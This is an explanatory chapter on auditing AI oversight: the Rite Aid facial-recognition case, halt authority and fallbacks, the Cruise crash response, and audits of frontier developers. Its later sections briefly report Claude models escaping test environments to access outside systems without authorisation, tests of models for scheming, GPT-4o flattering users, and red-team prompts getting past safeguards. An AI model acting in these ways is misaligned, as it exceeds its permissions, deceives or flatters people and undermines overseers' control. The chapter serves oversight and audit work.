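The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of US stores to look for people it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. The software compared shoppers' faces with a database of photographs and sent employees an alert when it found a match. Employees followed some of these shoppers, told others to leave, and sometimes called the police.

On 19 December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against Rite Aid, alleging that it had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it or measured false matches during its pilot. The first supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications. When Rite Aid switched to a second supplier, it again neither asked for nor received any test results. An auditor of change control would have looked for test results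 in the approval of the switch.

The monitoring had similar gaps, according to the complaint. The first system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second let employees label an alert a "Bad Match" or record what they had done, and company policy required an entry for every alert. But between December 2019 and July 2020, employees made no entry for about two thirds of the alerts.

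With that much missing, nobody could calculate the share of false matches. If employees had labelled half of the alerts they recorded as bad matches, the true share among all alerts could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on the alerts they didn't record.

Even so, the log contained clear evidence of errors. Employees in the Bronx, New York, added one photograph to the database in May 2020. By July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and all of those outcomes were bad matches. Across the whole log, more than 2,000 alerts, which may include some of these, placed the same person in distant cities within an implausibly short time. Rite Aid could have found these errors with a simple search of times and places, without waiting for employees to judge each match.

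The complaint also says that employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another false match, it says, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024, barred the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The settlement included no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money.

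For any automated biometric surveillance that the order still allowed, Rite Aid had to keep records that address most of the gaps in the complaint:

- a written assessment of the risks to consumers before use and at least once a year
- tests before use and at least once a year, under conditions close to real use, with error rates by race, sex, age and disability
- for each output, any judgment on whether it was inaccurate and any action that employees took because of it
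- an investigation of every complaint, with written confirmation to the consumer within seven days

The company also had to review its image database every month and remove any image linked to two or more inaccurate outputs. The bad matches that employees did record for the Bronx photograph would have been enough to remove it under that rule. But a photograph with only a few alerts could stay in the database if employees left the entries for those alerts blank, so an auditor would need to check that the entries are complete before relying on the review.

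Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in October 2025, after its second bankruptcy filing in less than two years, as Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*. The five-year ban still had more than three years to run, so nobody will learn how well these records would have worked for facial recognition there.

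## Who can stop the system?

Monitoring protects people only if someone can act on the problems it reveals. The intake manager at the housing office wrote "busy week" on the September alert and closed it. If the manager had instead decided to switch the model off, that might have changed nothing that day, because the model runs on the supplier's computers, the director was on leave, and nobody had planned how staff would sort the applications by hand.

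*Halt authority* is the assigned power and the practical means to suspend an AI system or stop its release. A director may have the power to stop a system but lack the password, which is held by an engineer who isn't permitted to use it. The organisation also needs a *fallback*, a process for doing the system's work while it is off.

### Five kinds of stop

| Action | In the housing office | Record | What the record leaves open |
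|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | A caseworker moves an unmarked application to the urgent queue | Override log | Whether anyone can switch off the marks for all applications |
| Suspend a function | The office turns off the marks, for every application or only for paper forms | Switch log with times | Whether staff could do the work in the meantime |
| Return to an earlier version | The supplier reinstalls the previous model | Deployment log with file fingerprints | Whether the earlier version works with today's form |
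| Stop a release | The director refuses to approve a new version | Release decision | Whether anyone can stop the version already in use |
| Retire the system | The office ends the contract and closes the accounts | Retirement plan, proof that access has ended | Whether the office could have stopped the model within a day |

An auditor who asks whether the office can stop the model may receive a log of 600 overrides. The log is good evidence that caseworkers correct individual marks, but not that the office can stop the model. Caseworkers can override marks only on applications they have opened, and the applications the model misses wait unopened for three weeks, so overrides would have done little about the September fault. A signed refusal to release a new version doesn't show that the office can stop the model either, because the old version keeps running.

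When an update causes a problem, returning to the earlier version is often the least disruptive way to stop it. OpenAI did this after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, and ChatGPT's users kept a working service. Going back would not have helped the housing office in September, because the office had added a field to the form that the earlier model did not read either.

Retiring a system is a slower decision than suspending it. Auditors using GAO's framework ask whether the organisation has measures for deciding when to retire a system and procedures for doing so (practice 4.4). One expert at GAO's forum gave the example of a system trained on 2019 traffic, which might have been useless in 2020 because the pandemic emptied the roads. A suspension should have an end date, by which someone decides whether to repair the system or retire it. Otherwise the system may keep its access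 to applicants' data with nobody in charge of it. An auditor can check that a system has been retired by trying an old account and looking for data that still flows to the supplier.

### The parts of halt authority

Each part of the authority to halt the system has its own record and test. One record is a *runbook*, which gives step-by-step instructions for a foreseeable emergency.

| Part | Record | Test |
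|---|---|---|
| A named person and a deputy | Delegation of authority, duty roster | Pick several past dates, including a holiday, and find out who could have decided |
| A trigger | Runbook, monitoring plan | Compare past results with the trigger and look for a stop |
| Technical access | Permission list | Ask the named person to log in and show the switch |
| Time to take effect | Drill report | Time a drill from the decision to the last mark |
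| A fallback | Staffing plan, drill report | Have staff sort a full day's applications without the model |
| Protection from reprisal | Policy, log of past stops and requests | Interview people who asked for a stop, and check what happened to them afterwards |
| Conditions for restarting | Restart approval | Compare the approval with test results for the repaired version |

A drill tests several parts at once. Suppose the office holds one at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday while the director is away. The deputy decides within ten minutes, but only the supplier's engineers have access to the switch, and the one who answers the phone wants the director's signature. The marks stop at 9:40 the next morning. The office's rule required a stop on the same day, so the control failed even though authority had been properly delegated to the deputy.

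The office could solve this without the supplier by adding a setting to its own queue software that ignores the marks. The supplier's model would keep producing scores, but nobody would use them.

A trigger needs a number and a deadline, because staff can argue for weeks about whether something is a "serious problem". The runbook could require the intake manager to suspend the marks the same day if estimated sensitivity falls below 80%, unless the director gives written reasons for continuing. As with a release, staff should also be able to request a stop on their own judgment.

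Protection from retaliation is the hardest part to test. Almost any organisation can produce a policy against it, but few have stopped a system often enough to show whether managers follow the policy. The auditor should also look at incentives, because a manager whose bonus depends on short waiting times has a reason to leave the model on even if nobody would punish a stop.

### Why a stop without a fallback comes late

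The office receives about 200 applications each working day. Without the model, staff can read 120. A ten-day stop would therefore leave 800 unread, about 32 of them urgent.

If staff choose 120 of each day's new applications at random and recognise every urgent one, they find 60% of urgent applications on the day of arrival. Even the old version of the model found 85%. Stopping the model would therefore delay more urgent applications than leaving it on, unless its sensitivity had fallen below 60%, so a sensible manager who knew this would wait to stop it until it was failing very badly.

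During the September fault, the model marked 25 applications a week as urgent. If ten of those were false alarms, as usual, it found only 15 of the 40 urgent applications that arrived each week. The fault continued for six weeks after the manager closed the alert.

| What the office could have done | Urgent applications found on the day, per week | Urgent applications delayed over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
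| Leave the faulty model on | 15 of 40 | 150 |
| Stop it and read 120 applications a day at random | 24 of 40 | 96 |
| Stop it and read those with the nearest eviction dates first | 36 of 40 | 24 |

For the last option, a clerk would spend two minutes on each application looking only for the eviction date, which would take just under seven hours a day. The figures are based on the assumption that the 120 applications caseworkers read would then include 90% of the urgent ones. The office would have to check that assumption on past applications, as it does when testing the model, because some families are in urgent need without facing eviction.

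With this fallback, stopping the model makes sense once its sensitivity falls below 90%. The auditor should therefore ask how well the fallback works before judging whether the stop trigger is too low.

### What the frameworks require

The frameworks differ in whether they require the ability to stop a system or a decision to stop it.

MANAGE 2.4, an outcome in the voluntary NIST framework, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for the organisation to give people responsibility for doing this and make sure they understand it, so it covers both the authority to stop a system and the means. But it depends on a clear statement of intended use. If the statement is vague, the organisation could argue that almost any result was consistent with it.

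Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An override log is evidence of the first ability only. The article does not set a trigger for stopping the system or a maximum time for doing so. It is also unclear what a "safe state" means for the housing-aid model, since switching it off harms nobody directly but leaves urgent applications in the ordinary queue.

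In the US, OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly, and to stop using a system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The memorandum does not specify who makes that second decision or how quickly, and it requires a fail-safe only "when practicable".

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "governable" principle requires its engineers to design systems so that people can disengage or deactivate any that show unintended behaviour. The systems should also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The word "unintended" leaves a gap, because a system can cause harm while behaving as its designers intended, as the health-care model that ranked patients by their expected costs did.

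GAO's 2021 framework mentions the "governable" principle, but none of the questions under its 31 practices covers an emergency stop. The closest cover delegated authority (1.2), system failure in the risk plan (1.6), human supervision (3.9) and retirement (4.4). The framework also describes "human-on-the-loop" supervision, in which a person watches a system and can take control when something unexpected happens, but no question tests whether the person can do so in time. An organisation could answer every question well and still need 17 hours to switch off a model. Auditors who use the framework should add a question about emergency stops and ask for a drill report.

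None of these provisions explicitly requires a fallback that can handle the workload.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An agent that sends messages and changes files is harder to stop cleanly than a model that returns a score. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

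A month earlier, Microsoft had published a 37-page draft code of conduct that it wants to use to guide how it develops its models from 2027, Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft asked for comments on the draft, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

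The draft concerns the model's behaviour, while halt authority concerns the organisation that uses it. An organisation needs both, because a model that always accepts shutdown will keep working if nobody on duty can reach the switch, and a switch is less useful if the model can bypass it.

Microsoft has not yet used its draft code of conduct in training, so an auditor cannot use the draft as evidence of how any current model behaves. The draft covers only Microsoft's in-house AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A buyer of a Microsoft product should therefore ask which company's model the product runs on.

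Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause harm. Suppose someone stops the housing office's agent after it tells a family that their application is complete but before it puts the application in the queue. The family will wait for an answer that nobody is preparing. To test for this, the office can stop the agent after each step of a practice case and look for unfinished work, scheduled jobs that will still run, and passwords that still work. The runbook should then assign someone to finish or reverse each step.

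### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

Cruise, a self-driving car company controlled by General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, so it directed the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still.

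The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, and Cruise (2024) filed its report with a California regulator. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report gives the following sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | A senior engineer posts in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car moved after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian underneath |
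| 3 October, 12:40 p.m. | Safety and engineering staff show senior leaders a chart of the car's movement and ask whether to ground the fleet until they have a fix; the leaders decide against it |
| 3 October, 6:05 p.m. | The crisis team holds its last meeting about the crash |
| 16 October | The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 24 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect |
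| 27 October | Cruise notifies NHTSA that it is pausing driverless operations everywhere |
| 2 November | Cruise files a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept the car still |

The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against grounding the fleet. They considered the data insufficient to justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

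Their argument had some force, since this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. But that record measures how often a car injures a pedestrian, and the engineers had raised the problem of what a car would do the next time someone was underneath it. Vogt reportedly said it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

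A trigger written in advance would have made the decision to stop the fleet easier. Cruise could have required a fleet-wide stop whenever a car moved with a person underneath, regardless of the fleet's average record. An auditor would also ask whether Cruise could have suspended only the pull-over after a collision and kept the cars in service.

Cruise had a playbook for its most serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people passed through the online crisis room, and the law firm concluded that nobody had taken overall charge of telling regulators what had happened.

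The DMV also had the authority to halt Cruise's driverless cars in California, but it didn't initially know about the dragging. Cruise employees met DMV officials on 3 October and tried to play a video of the whole crash, but connection problems probably disrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency. Its suspension took effect immediately but covered only driverless cars in California, where Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

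The DMV's questions for reinstatement are a good model for a restart approval. Cruise had to explain the root cause, show how it had tested its changes, describe new safety procedures and training, and explain why it had not shared complete data at first.

The law firm's report is good evidence of who decided what and when, but weak evidence of whether grounding the fleet on 3 October would have been right. Cruise and GM hired the firm to examine what the company had disclosed, and the firm did not assess the safety of the cars or interview the regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead the regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

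After the crash, Cruise's chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), and the company laid off about a quarter of its workforce, Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, which made the pause permanent.

### Commercial pressure

Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco when the crash happened, and its executives spent much of the first night trying to correct news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. One wrote that "we are drowning". On the morning of the suspension, Vogt phoned the head of the DMV to ask for an alternative. This doesn't prove that the company's growth plans decided the question at the 12:40 meeting. But the people who could stop the cars were also responsible for the success of the business, and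 an auditor should treat that as a weakness in the control's design.

One remedy is to let a safety officer stop a system for a short fixed period, such as 72 hours, without anyone's approval. The chief executive could end the stop early, but only by giving written reasons. If the safety officer was wrong, the company could lose a few days' revenue.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

An automatic stop is fast and does not require anyone to have the courage to intervene, but it depends on the software detecting what has gone wrong. After the crash, the Cruise car automatically carried out a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer, and in doing so dragged the pedestrian.

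False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the system stopped automatically whenever the housing office's weekly alert was triggered, which happens when two or more of 50 unmarked applications are urgent. Even with the model's sensitivity at 92%, chance alone would trigger a stop in about 1.2% of weeks, giving the office a 47% chance of at least one false stop in a year. Yet after the September fault, when about 25 of the 975 unmarked applications each week were urgent, the rule would have triggered a stop in only 37% of weeks.

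The harm from a false stop depends on the fallback. About 16 urgent applications arrive in two days. If staff read 120 applications a day at random, they would delay about six of the urgent ones, compared with about one if the model had stayed on. If they sorted by eviction date first, they would delay about two. An office with a good fallback can therefore use a more sensitive trigger.

Automatic stops suit faults that a computer can identify with near certainty, such as a model file whose fingerprint does not match the approved version, or an eviction-date field that is suddenly empty on every online form. When the evidence is statistical, as with the weekly sample, it is better to alert a person, who must decide by a deadline whether to stop the system. A person should also approve every restart, because the software that triggered the stop may not be able to tell whether the repair worked.

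### A power that nobody has used

If the office's log contains no stops in three years, the model may have worked well, or the people authorized to stop it may be unable to do so in practice.

The auditor can start by comparing the monitoring results with the trigger. If the results reached the trigger twice and nobody stopped the model or wrote down why not, the power to stop it is only nominal. If the results never reached the trigger, the auditor looks at the drills. A recent unannounced drill in which the marks stopped within an hour and staff kept up with the work is fair evidence that the office could stop the model. If there has been no drill, the auditor should report that nobody knows whether the office could stop it.

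The auditor should also ask staff whether they ever wanted to stop the model and didn't, or asked and were refused. At Cruise, staff raised the question of a stop on 3 October, but a log of stops would have had no entry for that day. The log should therefore include every request for a stop and, if it was refused, who refused it and why.

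## Questions for developers of the most capable models

The housing office handles 2,000 urgent applications a year, so it can count the ones its model misses and learn from them. A *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI models, cannot learn this way about the harms it most needs to prevent. For example, nobody has a failure rate for biological attacks planned with a model's help, and collecting one would require such attacks to happen. An auditor can still ask a frontier developer the same five questions, but has to look for different answers.

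### How the five questions change

A model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about viruses has too many intended uses for its developer to list them all. The developer can instead list the uses it forbids, and the auditor can check how the developer enforces that list. Developers often use a safety classifier, which screens the model's outputs.

Validation for catastrophic risks requires a developer to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, or that the safeguards will hold if it has one, whereas the housing-aid model's supplier has to show that its model can do a task. It is hard to show with a percentage that safeguards will hold. If a classifier blocks 99.9% of attempts to get help with a weapon, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the real chance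 could be higher.

Checking a model just before release is too late for some risks. Staff use new models internally first, and a model can cause harm at that stage if an employee misuses it, a thief copies it or it takes harmful actions by itself. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that outside reviews largely ignored internal use.

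The auditor should ask three times about readiness, monitoring and who has the authority to call a halt: before a large training run, before staff start using the model, and before release.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

The three levels of audit introduced earlier (model, system and governance) go out of date at different rates.

| Level | Example question | How fast the answer goes out of date | What it leaves open |
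|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the classifier block determined attackers? | Fast, because attackers find new methods and developers change the model | Whether a thief could copy the model |
| System | Would staff detect and contain an attack that got through? | Moderately fast | How often attacks get through |
| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Slowly | Whether the safeguards they relied on work |

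Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of one model would miss about two of the three released that year. They also describe how quickly a threat can change. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work.

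The paper recommends yearly audits for governance and for stable systems such as access control. Audits every three or six months suit model tests and fast-changing controls, especially after an incident or an unexpected gain in ability. For sudden problems, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, which is 40 to 50% of the average time between releases. A rapid review gives only limited assurance.

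Software can check some controls continuously, for example by testing whether logs are complete. This saves staff from answering repeated requests, but someone then has to audit the software.

### The evidence table

Gomez and colleagues list records that an auditor would need for reasonable assurance about a frontier developer, each with an example of a *control test*, a check on whether the control works. The most useful for the five questions are these:

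| Record | What it should contain | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Limits on dangerous abilities and the safeguards required at each level | Find documented cases where the framework stopped or materially changed a decision |
| Board and risk committee minutes | Unredacted discussions, challenges and decisions | Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
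| Statement of risk limits | Numerical limits for each type of risk | Compare release decisions with the limits and list every breach or exception |
| Red-team reports | Unredacted logs of attacks and the model's responses | Check that repairs fix the cause and not just the prompts in the report |
| Capability evaluations | Detailed results for biological, chemical, cyber and other dangerous abilities | Confirm that testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do |
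| Incident reports | Causes of confirmed misuse or failure, and corrections | Check that each incident led to a suitable change in the model, the controls or company policy |

The test for the safety framework is the most revealing, but a company that finds no cases where the framework changed a decision has not necessarily failed, because its models may never have come close to a limit. The auditor can check by listing the test results that came closest to a limit and reading what staff wrote at the time. If several results were close and nobody discussed a delay or an extra safeguard, the framework probably had little influence.

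Numerical limits make breaches easier to find, but some are hard to test. A company can write "zero tolerance" for help with biological weapons, but no number of successful tests can prove a failure rate of zero, just as the housing office could not prove that its system never mixed up two households. The auditor should ask what test result the company would accept as good enough and who chose it.

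A *red team* attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose the team finds 40 prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and the repaired model refuses 38 of them. The auditor asks a specialist to write 40 new prompts that use the same tricks in different words, and 22 of them work, so the company has mostly taught the model to recognise the prompts in the report. The auditor needs the unredacted report for this test because a summary such as "we found and fixed several weaknesses" does not describe the tricks.

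Capability evaluations can also underestimate a model's abilities. A model that refuses to answer questions about making a toxin will score low even if it could answer them. Testers therefore need *elicitation*, methods that bring out a model's full ability, such as giving it better tools, allowing it more attempts or testing a version trained not to refuse. The auditor should check how long the testers spent on elicitation and which methods they used, and compare both with what a determined attacker could manage.

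### Capability thresholds

A readiness threshold for an ordinary system is usually a minimum, such as finding 90% of urgent applications. A *capability threshold* instead describes a dangerous ability. Once a model has it, the developer must put stronger safeguards in place before going further.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, set a "High" threshold for models that could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before releasing a model that reached this threshold, and also during development if the model reached a higher threshold, "Critical". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, had a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that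 crossed it required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

Both frameworks called for one report on what the model could do and another on whether the safeguards were adequate. An auditor would use these to check each decision:

- The capability report shows whether the model crossed the threshold, if it identifies the version, the tests, the elicitation methods and the results that would count as crossing.
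- The signed decision shows who accepted that conclusion and when.
- The safeguards report shows whether protection was ready before the first use that required it.

Showing that a model has not crossed a capability threshold takes more evidence than showing that it has, because a poor test can miss an ability but rarely detects one the model lacks. A developer should therefore treat a dangerous ability as present until tests rule it out. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, but applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out.

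Terms such as "meaningfully" and "significantly" leave a lot to judgment. The auditor should look for a working definition that predates the results, such as how much better novices must do with the model than with a search engine. Companies also revise their frameworks, so the auditor needs the version in force on the day of each decision and should ask about any threshold loosened shortly before a model would have crossed it.

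### What the law requires

Illinois was the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, also includes rules on access, retention and publication for the audit results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording.

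| Rule | Force | Independent audit | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, from the start of 2027 | Every year from 2028 | Safety framework, reports before release, summaries of risk assessments, audit results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from 1 January 2027 | Not required | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Law, since January 2026 | Not required | Safety framework, reports before release, incident reports within 15 days |
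| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Signatories choose who assesses their risk management | Safety framework, report on each model, assessment for the board |

The RAISE Act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Without an audit requirement, an outsider in New York or California can read a developer's framework but has no right to see whether staff follow it. California's law protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that staff aren't following the framework.

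The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers models that can serve many purposes, and its strictest part applies to those that pose "systemic" risks. Under commitment 8, a signatory must assign responsibility for assessing whether it manages these risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the company can give this job to its own auditors or to an outside firm. An auditor would ask for the written assignment, the latest assessment and the minutes of the board's discussion of it.

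The public versions of all these records can omit a lot. California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Signatories of the EU code give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and can publish summaries without the sensitive details. An auditor should ask for the unredacted text and compare it with the public version, because a developer may have redacted dangerous information, such as instructions for an attack, or only an embarrassing test result.

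Even a document without redactions can be incomplete. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". To find omissions, the auditor again needs the log of every test run.

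### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

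The accord creates no legal duty to have an audit. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) described its terms in much the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino mentions no audit interval, minimum level of access or duty to publish findings.

The accord is still useful to an auditor, who can use its promises as audit criteria. The auditor can ask any of the six companies for the external auditor's contract, the internal team's reports and the committee's minutes. If a company has no external auditor a year after signing, the auditor can report a broken promise, though not a breach of the law.

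### Access and secrecy

A developer has good reason to be careful about what it shows an auditor. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A detailed description of a classifier could help an attacker get around it. But an auditor who sees only the developer's policies can't judge whether the safeguards work.

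Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might need into four types. *Structural* information, such as organisation charts and minutes, is the least sensitive. *Procedural* information describes how controls should work. *Operational* information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff do. *Technical* information includes weights, logs and raw test results. Without operational information, the auditor can assess how controls are designed but not how they operate. Without technical information, the auditor can give little or no assurance about the model itself and should say so in the conclusion.

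A company can reduce the danger with *tiered access*, which gives each auditor only what their task requires. In the paper's version, general auditors read policies and other governance records on the company's ordinary systems. A few technical specialists examine weights and red-team logs in a *clean room*, a computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data. The company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the specialists do. For the most sensitive material, they may have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters.

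Developers can also limit an auditor's time or number of queries. The evaluation group Apollo Research received limited access to the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for a fixed period to test the models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Auditors can answer some questions without access to the model. METR, another evaluation group, used only documents about the method to review how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous levels of ability. METR could recommend improvements, but such a review does not establish that the reported results are correct.

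A clean room protects the developer's secrets but does less to protect the auditor's independence, because the developer decides what goes into it. The auditor should choose samples from a complete list, run new tests as well as read old results, and keep working notes that the company cannot edit. The access log shows which files the auditor opened, so a board member who reads that the auditor "reviewed the red-team evidence" can check how many reports that included.

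### Who pays, and what counts as passing

As in other audits, employees have better access than outside firms but less independence. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Staff who move from a safety team to the audit team should wait before auditing controls they helped build.

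This arrangement gives auditors some distance from managers, but no power over the company. Amodei compared independent monitoring of Anthropic with bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right that Anthropic's monitors lack this backing, but monitoring without penalties still has some value, because an auditor who can publish unfavourable findings without the company's permission can warn customers and lawmakers. The auditor's contract should therefore state who can block publication, who can end the contract, and whether the company must pay for work that reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

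Auditors of frontier developers have few agreed criteria. The Transparency Coalition considers the voluntary NIST framework the only generally recognised one for AI risk. That framework sets no pass mark for a classifier or a red-team test. Without a common standard, an auditor mostly checks a company against its own safety framework, so a company can pass more easily if its framework is weak.

Several efforts from 2026 could help:

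- **California** passed two measures on auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditing organisations. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.
- **Virginia** passed HB 797, which directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation.
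- **The accord's signatories** agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.
- **Anthropic's chief executive** proposed five principles for a federal law in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include testing and auditing, and *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

Registers and licences can exclude incompetent auditors, but a licensed auditor still needs to know what result is good enough. If the companies write that standard themselves, they have an obvious interest in choosing one they already meet. States could reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for each requirement and inviting critics to challenge them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from liability for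 harm. A company could not then use a clean audit as a complete defence, so it would have a reason to fix problems the audit criteria missed.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its *alignment*, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

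The delay is useful evidence that Anthropic can put off a major training run for safety reasons, which many developers promise in their safety frameworks but few outsiders see. It is weaker evidence of halt authority in general, because it did not affect Anthropic's existing models, so no customer lost a service or needed a fallback. Withdrawing a model that millions of people already use would be a much harder test.

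The announcement also leaves out several parts of halt authority. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main paragraph, in which Amodei writes that "we" decided to require a higher standard but does not say who decided, which results fell short or what standard the company must meet before pretraining starts. If the chief executive alone made the decision, an auditor can learn little from it about whether a safety officer could have forced the pause.

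An outsider can verify that Amodei made the announcement and may later learn roughly when training began, but can't tell whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November or whether something else, such as late chips, would have delayed the run anyway. An auditor with inside access could check four records: the training schedule from before the decision, the minutes of the decision, the logs of what the computers did during the six weeks, and the security and alignment results that led to the delay. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to check these records.

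Anthropic had also slowed some of its work earlier in the year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called those changes a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. A written trigger would partly meet this request, because outsiders could ask whether the company had reached it.

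Whether the delay made anyone safer is a separate question. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. The group thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require international coordination.

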